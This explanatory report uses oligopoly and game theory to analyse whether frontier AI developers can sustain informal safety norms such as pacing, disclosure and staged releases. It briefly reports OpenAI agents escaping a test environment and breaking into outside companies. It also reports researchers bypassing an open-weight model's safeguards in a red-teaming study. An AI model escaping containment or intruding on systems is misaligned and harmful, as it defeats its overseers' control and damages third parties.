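# Informal safety norms among a few frontier AI developers: when they hold, why firms defect, and whether good practice spreads

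## Who are the frontier developers, and what is an informal norm among them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Its models hold conversations, write code, carry out research tasks and find security flaws in other people's software, and the heads of some of these companies warn that the same abilities could do great harm. Law covers part of what the companies do, but much of their other restraint is not enforced by any court or regulator. It consists of policies they publish about themselves, pledges they sign together, customs about when to release a model and, in 2026, decisions to train more slowly. Economists have long studied whether rivals can keep such an arrangement going when each could gain by dropping it. The answer depends on how many rivals there are, how closely matched they are and what exactly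 they expect of one another.

### The firms and the gaps between them

As of December 2026, the three core frontier developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini). Membership beyond these three is less clear, but the usual candidates are xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Looking back on 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases of early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build frontier or near-frontier models. By any of these counts, the group is small enough for each member to watch all the others.

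The leading American developers are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capability index, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 about three and a half months later, six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December. The margins of error on the last three scores overlap, so their order is uncertain. Those figures are a year old, and the lead has changed since. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

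The competitive fringe consists of developers outside the leading group who do not share its norms. Many of them publish open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters and nobody can recall them afterwards. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists makers including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which are all Chinese, as well as Meta. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The fringe is therefore mostly but not entirely Chinese, and Meta belongs partly to the fringe and partly to the leading group.

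Estimates of the fringe's lag run from about two months to ten, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people measure. Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows daily until someone releases a better model. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for hacking skill, at six to seven months according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data are public and eight to ten where they are private. The private figure is probably the better guide, because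 developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

Sorting by country gives a similar result. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. As Raschka points out, all these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. The leaders' true advantage may therefore be larger than the published one, and it grows whenever they hold a model back.

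### What counts as a norm

An informal norm is a practice that rivals share and expect one another to keep, though no court or regulator enforces it. The expectation matters because complying is a burden, and a firm that accepts it usually does so on the understanding that its rivals are doing the same.

A law differs from an informal norm because the state punishes a breach whatever rivals do. A contract differs because the parties have agreed terms and can enforce them in court. A commitment is a developer's stated promise about its own conduct, made alone or with others. It can help start a norm but is not itself one. OpenAI's charter shows that these categories can overlap. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead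 (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise merely to stop competing might be purely unilateral, whereas assisting a rival presumably needs the rival's consent and so an agreement. Felstead adds that the clause has no measurable criteria. Without them, a rival could hardly tell when to expect OpenAI to stop competing.

Coincidence is harder to rule out, and firms that slow down in response to the same news are not keeping a norm. In August 2026 the leading labs all seemed to be holding back, and Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared them to Formula 1 drivers under a yellow flag, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake. But Siegler conceded that the labs had no formal agreement, and the yellow-flag rule is more like a law, since stewards punish drivers who break it. The labs also had reasons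 of their own to slow down. OpenAI had paused training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release.

One way to tell a norm from restraint that each firm chose independently is to ask how a firm would react if it learned that a rival had quietly gone back to full speed. If it would complain or feel released from its own restraint, there was a norm, but if it would carry on as before, its restraint never depended on the rival. Outsiders can rarely run this test, so there is good reason to be cautious about inferring a norm when several developers do the same thing in the same month.

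Defection means breaking a norm, or quietly weakening one's compliance with it, while rivals still follow it. A fringe developer that never took part in the norm cannot defect, however much harm it does. In a ratchet, one firm's safety practice leads others to adopt it, and the practice is not later withdrawn. A ratchet can also lower standards, as when one firm halves its testing period, the others follow, and none of them restores it.

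### Four kinds of norm

The practices that developers might expect of one another differ in what they cost and in how easily rivals can check them.

| Kind of norm | What compliance costs | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing test results | Little: staff time and some embarrassment | Whether a report came out, but not what its writers omitted |
| Safeguards on deployed models | A moderate amount: engineering, computing power, users annoyed by refusals | A good deal, since outsiders can test a released model |
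| Withholding or staging a release | Sales forgone for weeks or months | A release at once; a withheld model only if its maker mentions it |
| Slowing training | The most: ground lost to every rival that does not slow | Almost nothing from outside |

Disclosure usually requires little sacrifice from a company, except when the news is bad, as it was when OpenAI described its agents' break-ins. Companies have also gone beyond reporting on themselves. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation exercise, but Felstead notes that it covered only models already on the market.

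Safeguards are the easiest of the four to check. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques for bypassing the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build working cyberattacks on its own. The techniques succeeded 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to reproduce the results for that model.

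A staged release can give defenders a useful head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same sort and is free for anyone to download, followed in August, according to Lambert's timeline. The defenders' head start therefore lasted about four months, which is close to the average lag of the fringe. A leader that holds a model back for much longer gives up sales while the protection runs out.

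Slowing training is harder for outsiders to observe because it happens inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses "pacing" to mean giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, without halting training or technical progress. Amodei proposes giving a team of outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to pace. Rivals would need some such check even when a firm announces its slowdown, since the announcement gives little idea of the effect. According to the modelling in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run in late 2026, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement.

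### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models that give opposite answers to whether a firm would keep a norm that costs it money. Suppose developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep a norm, such as three months of testing before release, or to defect and release immediately. Each cell of the tables lists A's payoff first, then B's, in arbitrary units.

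In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | B keeps | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the norm, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping the norm and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept the norm.

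If the firms exchange promises beforehand, the numbers in the table stay the same. A gains 2 by breaking its promise if it believes B, and 1 if it doesn't. B can work this out, so it has no reason to trust A. The promise is therefore worthless when the firms play only once, though repeated play can change that.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each could catch a hare alone. Only one payoff is different. A firm that defects while its rival keeps the norm now gets 2 instead of 5:

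| | B keeps | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the norm, A does best by keeping it too, since 3 is more than 2. If B defects, A still does best by defecting. Mutual keeping and mutual defection are therefore both stable, in that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping the norm. Keeping it gives A 3p on average, while defecting gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so keeping is better when p is above one half. A promise from B can raise p above one half, and A then has nothing to gain by defecting.

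Even here, a promise may not be enough, because a firm that means to defect would make the same one. It gets 2 if its rival keeps the norm and 1 if the rival does not, so it also wants to be trusted. Having more firms makes cooperation harder too. Suppose there are four firms, and one defector among A's three rivals does A as much harm as B's defection did above. A then needs a better than even chance that all three will keep the norm. If they decide independently, each must be about 79% likely to do so, or 84% with five firms. The length of the fringe's lag matters so much because promises among the leaders achieve nothing if a fringe developer is close enough behind to count as one of the players and is certain not to keep the norm.

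Which game the developers are in is disputed. Axios calls their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. The same is true of the stag hunt, since a firm that is the only one to keep the norm gets 0 in both tables. The games differ in whether a developer would slow down too or sprint for the lead if it were sure that all its rivals had slowed.

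Most of the public evidence fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing "is in everyone's interest". Firms in a stag hunt would welcome a rule that bound everybody, but so would firms in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would get 3 instead of 1. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, published by ABC News in November 2026, reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. A firm would speed up in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if it doubted that its rivals would slow down.

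The games differ in how much a firm gains by defecting while its rivals keep the norm, and people who know the industry disagree about the size of that gain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real" but argues that staff, and sometimes customers and the press, reward responsible firms strongly enough that other firms follow. If he is right, the reward of 5 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is too high, but his is one chief executive's account of his own company's strategy. The petition's signers, some of them Anthropic employees, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from easing off.

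The reward for breaking a norm may also differ from one norm to another. A developer gains little by hiding test results that its rivals publish, but might gain a great deal by training at full speed while they wait. A promise could well be enough to secure disclosure, but it is much less likely to be enough to slow training.

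## When does oligopoly theory say that rivals will keep an unenforced agreement?

A promise doesn't stop rivals from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. But companies deal with each other repeatedly, and one that breaks a norm this year may suffer for it next year. Economists worked out when that prospect deters firms from defecting by studying oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers. Their standard case is a group of firms that all charge a high price although no contract obliges them to. This harms buyers, whereas a safety norm might benefit the public, but firms face the same temptation to defect in both cases.

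### The basic condition

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can react to past conduct. Let T be a firm's payoff from defecting alone, R its payoff from mutual restraint and P its payoff from mutual racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A payoff two periods away gets a weight of δ², and so on.

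Suppose both firms follow a simple rule: keep the norm for as long as everybody has kept it, and after any defection race for ever. A firm that keeps the norm receives R in every period, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ). A firm that defects now receives T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the norm is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

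Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a firm gains in the period when it defects, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the firm's loss in each period of racing that follows. With the numbers above, the fraction is 2/4, so restraint holds if each firm values the next period's payoff at least half as much as the current period's.

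Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) argue in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* that a threat to retaliate deters defection only if retaliation would hurt the defector enough and the other firms would want to carry it out. A permanent return to racing easily meets the second condition, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

This reasoning requires R to exceed P, which it doesn't in a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). There, T is 2.4, P is 2 and R is 1, so two reckless players do better than two careful ones. The fraction is 3.5, and a discount factor can't exceed 1. Restraint becomes worthwhile only because reckless players build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, a player in a careful pair expects 59 points, and one in a reckless pair expects 68 multiplied by the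 chance of escaping that loss. Careful play therefore has the higher expected score once the risk passes about 13%.

Whether frontier developers meet this first requirement depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. Altman's remark that pacing "is in everyone's interest" implies that R exceeds P. A developer that thinks the danger is small, or expects to win the race, may disagree.

### Slow detection and a game that may end

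The calculation so far assumes that rivals respond in the very next period. The detection lag is the time between a defection and the moment rivals can see it and respond. If it lasts k periods, the defector collects T for k periods before racing begins, and its total payoff is

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Setting this against R/(1 − δ) and rearranging as before gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

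With k = 4 and the same payoffs, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. Rivals must respond soon enough that the firm still values payoffs at that point at least half as much as current ones.

A firm that discounts the future only because money earns interest can easily meet that requirement. At 10% a year, the weight it gives to future profits takes about seven years to halve, so a lag of several months would hardly matter. A technology company is more likely to act impatiently because it thinks the game may soon end.

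If the game ends after each period with probability h, and nothing the firms did earlier matters afterwards, a payoff in the next period counts for δ(1 − h) instead of δ. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 that sees a 15% chance of an ending each period behaves as if its discount factor were 0.81, which is too low to sustain the norm with a four-period lag. A developer that sees a 50% chance each year of a decisive end to the race, and has no other reason for impatience, halves the weight it puts on the future every 12 months. To deter it from defecting, rivals must be able to detect and respond to a defection within a year. If it puts the chance at 90% a year, they have less than four months.

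Ivaldi and colleagues reach a similar result for markets in which one firm may make an innovation that drives out its rival. With two firms and a probability ρ of such an innovation in each period, the required discount factor is 1/(2(1 − ρ)). It rises from 0.5 when ρ is zero to 0.625 when ρ is 20%, and to 1, which no firm can meet, when ρ is 50%. The value of the innovation does not affect this threshold because their model assumes a firm is equally likely to make it whether or not it cheats. That assumption fits AI badly, since a developer that trains faster than its rivals presumably improves its chance of pulling ahead. If cheating does raise a firm's chance of making the innovation, a more valuable innovation gives it more reason to defect.

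The length of the lag depends on the norm. Rivals see a release at once, but a secret training run may stay hidden for months. Rivals also need time to respond. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers, because a large, infrequent contract makes cheating more profitable and delays punishment. A big training run is more like a bulk contract than a daily sale. Norms about release therefore meet the speed condition fairly well, but norms about training do not unless something like the resident evaluators Amodei proposes shortens the lag.

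### How many firms are too many?

The number of firms matters most in a market where all of them sell the same product and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. Let n firms share a monopoly profit equally, so that R is 1/n of that profit. A firm that undercuts the others by a penny takes all of it, so T is the whole profit. After that, competition drives everyone's profit to zero, so P = 0. The condition becomes

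δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Each additional firm makes cheating more tempting, because a cheater has more rivals to take customers from, and makes keeping the agreement less rewarding, because each firm's share is smaller. The table also includes the delay before cheating is detected.

| Number of firms | Response after 1 period | Response after 4 periods | Response after 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
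| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the number of companies among AI developers, because a company that skips a month of testing does not win all of its rivals' customers. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the difficulty of getting more companies to settle on the same norm.

Economists have also tested in the laboratory how the number of firms affects collusion. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; final version 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports a new series with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Participants chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The benchmark was the Nash level, at which each firm produces what is best for itself given what the others produce. A group that colludes produces less than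 that to keep the price up. Pairs managed some collusion. Groups of three tended to produce at the Nash level. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced at or above the Nash level.

Later experiments also mostly found more collusion when there were fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* surveys them and reports that one team found collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another team found more collusion with two firms than with three, though the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. Both results come from treatments in which the players could not communicate, which limits how far they apply to AI companies, whose heads publish essays addressed to one another.

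*Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) finds that the European Commission, when reviewing mergers, expects tacit collusion almost only in markets with two roughly equal firms. This is evidence of what a regulator believes, not of how firms behave. By contrast, Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often very unequal in size. Members of such cartels usually talk to one another, which may be why they can manage with more firms. Frontier AI has three core developers, or five with xAI and Meta, which is at or beyond the limit for tacit cooperation but well within the range that has worked for firms that communicate.

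### Secret defection and false alarms

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) assumes that sellers want to collude and argues that secret price-cutting stops them. A seller can offer a discount to a few customers, and its rivals must work out from their own sales whether anyone is cheating.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, illustrate the difficulty of detecting cheating with six sellers and 60 buyers who each choose a seller at random every week. An honest seller expects ten sales a week, but by chance alone it will make fewer than ten in about half of all weeks, and fewer than eight in about half of those. It may need many weeks to tell whether a rival is cheating or it is just having bad luck, and a cheat profits in the meantime. Detection takes longer when a firm's sales vary more from week to week.

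Stigler also showed that secret discounts become harder to hide as more customers receive them. If rivals have a probability p of hearing about any one discount, they have a probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of hearing about at least one of n discounts. If p is 1%, that probability is 63% for 100 customers and nearly 100% for 1,000. Cheats therefore prefer to offer discounts to a few large buyers. They cannot hide a discount where a government opens sealed bids in public and reads out every price, a system Stigler called the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts.

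A model release is close to a public bid, since rivals can test the product themselves. Weakening a test inside the company is more like a private discount to one large customer. Stigler's formula suggests that rivals might detect a secret training run, because many employees would have to know about it. If each of 100 employees independently had a 1% chance of letting it slip, there would be a 63% chance that rivals heard about the run. But they would learn little from this about which safety steps the company had skipped.

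Imperfect information can also lead firms to punish one another when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see the market price but not their rivals' output, while demand varies at random. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume colluding. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that low demand caused the fall in price. They carry out the punishment anyway, because otherwise cheating would become profitable.

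Ivaldi and colleagues give a simplified version with two firms, in which demand sometimes vanishes and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether this has happened or its rival has undercut it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a price war of two periods is enough to deter cheating if demand vanishes in 20% of periods, but it must last eight periods if demand vanishes in 40%. Between those two cases, the value of the arrangement to each firm falls from about three times one period's joint profit to about one, compared with five if demand never vanished. Above roughly 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

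A developer that has agreed to slow its training faces the same puzzle when a rival releases an unexpectedly strong model, because the rival may have secretly trained at full speed or may have made an honest discovery. A norm on pace could therefore break down from time to time even if no one defected, and outsiders would easily conclude that someone had.

AI does not fit this model closely, though. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms choose only output, and neither assumption holds for frontier AI. Their firms can also return to the same collusive arrangement after a price war, while developers keep whatever capabilities they gained during a burst of racing. Long-lasting factories raise a similar problem. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a finding that firms cannot collude on building capacity at all if plants never wear out and demand never grows, because rivals have to accept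 whatever a defector has already built. Retaliation becomes somewhat more effective if plants wear out quickly. AI models are short-lived by that standard, since rivals have often overtaken a leading model within months.

Firms in any industry find it hard to collude on research. Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because rivals struggle to observe it and its results are uncertain and arrive late. This is probably the most discouraging conclusion in the oligopoly literature for anyone who hopes that developers will slow down together without inspection. However, their analysis covers firms that care only about profit, and it leaves out any danger that the research might pose to the firms themselves.

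### Booms and contact in several markets

An agreement can be harder to sustain when demand is high than when it is low. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984; journal version 1986), Rotemberg and Saloner let demand vary but assume that every firm can see it before setting a price. In a boom there are more customers to steal, so the gain from cheating is unusually large. The punishment is no larger than usual, because it comes later, when demand will on average be ordinary. In a two-firm example from Ivaldi and colleagues, demand that swings 50% above and below its average raises the discount factor required to sustain the agreement from 0.5 to 0.6.

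When demand is high, the firms in this model can keep their agreement by lowering the price until cheating is no longer profitable, then raising it again when demand falls. The equivalent in AI would be a group of developers that all cut their testing from three months to one when a major advance is within reach.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the theory in price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both when demand was high. But *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. It did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high margins, as the theory predicts.

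Steady growth, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to keep, because future profits are larger than present ones. If a market with two firms grows by 25% a period, the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The AI industry is growing fast, but which result applies to it depends on what its executives expect. A company that expects the market to keep growing every year has more and more to lose if the agreement breaks down. But if it believes the next model will settle who leads, it is in the same position as a firm in Rotemberg and Saloner's boom and will be tempted to defect now.

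Firms that meet in several markets can sometimes use one to support cooperation in another (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990, *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*). Ivaldi and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that have one market to themselves and share a second with a third company. On its own, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 in the first market and 0.67 in the second. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, the two firms can sustain cooperation in both at 0.6, provided they give the third company a larger share of the second market. At that discount factor, the two firms would lose more from ending cooperation in the first market than they would gain by cheating there, and the excess loss helps deter them from cheating in the second. If cooperation were equally hard to sustain in both markets, linking them would not help.

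AI developers have contact in several areas. They sell chatbots, coding tools and business services to the same customers, recruit the same researchers and could share findings about security flaws. A developer could threaten to stop sharing such findings if a rival trained in secret. Whether such threats change much is uncertain. Most studies of industries such as airlines and banking find that contact in several markets softens competition. But in *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2020) studied two companies that lead the Israeli markets for both hummus and instant coffee, and estimated that contact in both markets could raise prices and profits by less than one percentage point. They attributed this partly to the presence of smaller competitors, which frontier AI also has.

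### Unequal firms and newcomers

Collusion is easier among similar firms. A firm with lower costs than its rivals gains more by undercutting them and suffers less in a price war, so it needs a stronger reason to cooperate. Unequal capacity also makes collusion harder. In Ivaldi and colleagues' example of two firms whose combined capacity exceeds demand, the discount factor required for collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when one firm has twice the capacity of the other.

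Firms can reduce the problem by giving a larger share of the profits to the firm that is more tempted to defect, but this doesn't always work. Suppose that two firms each have a discount factor of 0.8 and a third is more impatient. Each patient firm needs at least 20% of the profits to keep the agreement, which leaves up to 60% for the third. That is enough if the third firm's discount factor is 0.4 or more. Below that, no division of the profits gives all three firms enough reason to keep the agreement.

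The leading developers score similarly on public tests but are less equal in other ways. Google earns large profits outside AI and could survive a long race, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on staying near the front. Developers also have no obvious way to compensate a rival that is tempted to break the agreement, since they cannot easily hand over a share of the lead. They may not know which rival is most tempted, because some developers have unreleased models that outsiders have never seen.

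New entrants weaken an agreement because a defector has less to lose from retaliation if entry would compete away its profits anyway. With two firms and a probability μ in each period that an entrant wipes out that period's profits, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement is 1/(2 − μ). It is 0.5 when entry is impossible and 0.67 when μ is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. Ivaldi and colleagues place entry barriers among the few factors that can determine on their own whether an agreement holds.

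The cost of computing power keeps most companies away from the frontier, but the competitive fringe still follows only a few months behind. That gap may be wide enough for a norm that delays each release by a few weeks. During a year-long pause, however, the fringe could catch up while the leaders wait, and R would then fall over time.

A norm can therefore satisfy the condition at first and fail it later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between two countries and finds that they can sustain cooperation only until about month 19. If they also commit to the same safety research, the payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, and the pause can last until about month 25. This small change in payoff extends the pause by more than six months, which suggests that such predictions depend heavily on payoffs that nobody can measure well.

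### Racing always remains an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when the discount factor is high enough, but permanent racing is also one, however patient the firms are. A firm that expects the others to race in every period, whatever it does, can do no better than race too. Rotemberg and Saloner make this point about the competitive price in their own model, and Ivaldi and colleagues add that theory cannot predict which equilibrium an industry will reach.

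Adding up the payoffs over time shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.8 and that each firm chooses between two plans. One is to keep the norm until somebody breaks it and then race, and the other is to race from the start. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a payoff of 0 for a firm that keeps the norm alone, the totals are as follows, with A's payoff first:

| | B keeps until someone defects | B always races |
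|---|---|---|
| **A keeps until someone defects** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **A always races** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which promises can help. Keeping the norm is now worthwhile for A if it sees at least a one-in-seven chance that B will keep it too. A less patient firm would need more trust in its rival. With a discount factor of 0.6, it would need an even chance, and at exactly 0.5 it would have to be certain.

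The classic papers barely explain where that trust comes from. Carlton and Peltzman observe that Stigler never made clear how sellers act on their wish to collude. Green and Porter thought their own arrangement was so complex that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to set it up. Even willing firms may not know what a norm requires. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion breaks an understanding about prices, and developers could similarly ask whether a small experimental run breaks an understanding to slow training.

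Rivals can sometimes coordinate without an agreement by following a leader, but the result tends to be weaker. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that know only that everyone will at least match a price increase, and have no shared idea of who should lead or how high to go. The price settles below the best one they could have sustained. Developers who tighten their safety practices only by copying one another may likewise stop short of the restraint they would all have been willing to keep.

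## What changes when rivals race for a lead and share the danger?

In the standard oligopoly models, a firm that cheats profits only until its rivals respond. A developer that breaks a safety norm might gain a lead that its rivals never close, which makes defection more tempting. But a disaster at one developer could ruin all of them, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. Models of AI races include both forces but differ on whether self-interest alone can slow a race, mostly because they use different assumptions about what rivals can see and whether they can react.

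### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

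Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Adding teams lowers s because a team's own carelessness hurts it only when it wins, and each team wins less often in a larger field.

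More knowledge usually makes this race more dangerous too. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e, so at e = 1 a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
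| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

As an exception, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

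Frontier developers have similar capabilities and can look up one another's test scores, and both conditions make the race more dangerous in this model. But each team in the model decides once and cannot respond to the others, so no norm can form. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result step by step, with each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others. Teams that can see one another's cuts could instead promise to stay careful for as long as their rivals do.

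*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a number in the two-firm games described earlier. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same, if both gain a lot from mutual restraint (a high R) and if both do badly when neither holds back (a low P). It also helps if a company would gain little by exploiting its rival's restraint (a low T) and would lose little if the rival exploited its restraint. Shared danger encourages cooperation mainly by lowering P. Working out how much danger it takes to hold two firms back requires a model in which they can watch each other over time.

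### How much danger makes pacing pay?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) gives the fullest answer. In its model, two profit-seeking firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

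A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of capability it adds and falls at a smaller rate β with each unit its rival adds. If both firms advance together, each firm's profit therefore grows at a rate of α − β per unit of progress.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of r, pacing for ever is worth

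1/(r − g(α − β))

for each unit of current profit. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but a constant hazard λ reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing for ever is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger than the other, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The discount rate doesn't affect whether pacing or racing is worth more. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the hazard reaches 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster a year. At a discount rate of r = 0.2, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit, while racing is worth 8.3 years at a hazard of 0.02 and only 5 at a hazard of 0.1.

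Even when both firms prefer pacing, neither may want to slow down alone. If the leading firm slows to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. That is more than the (1 − g)(α − β) it would give up if both slowed, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

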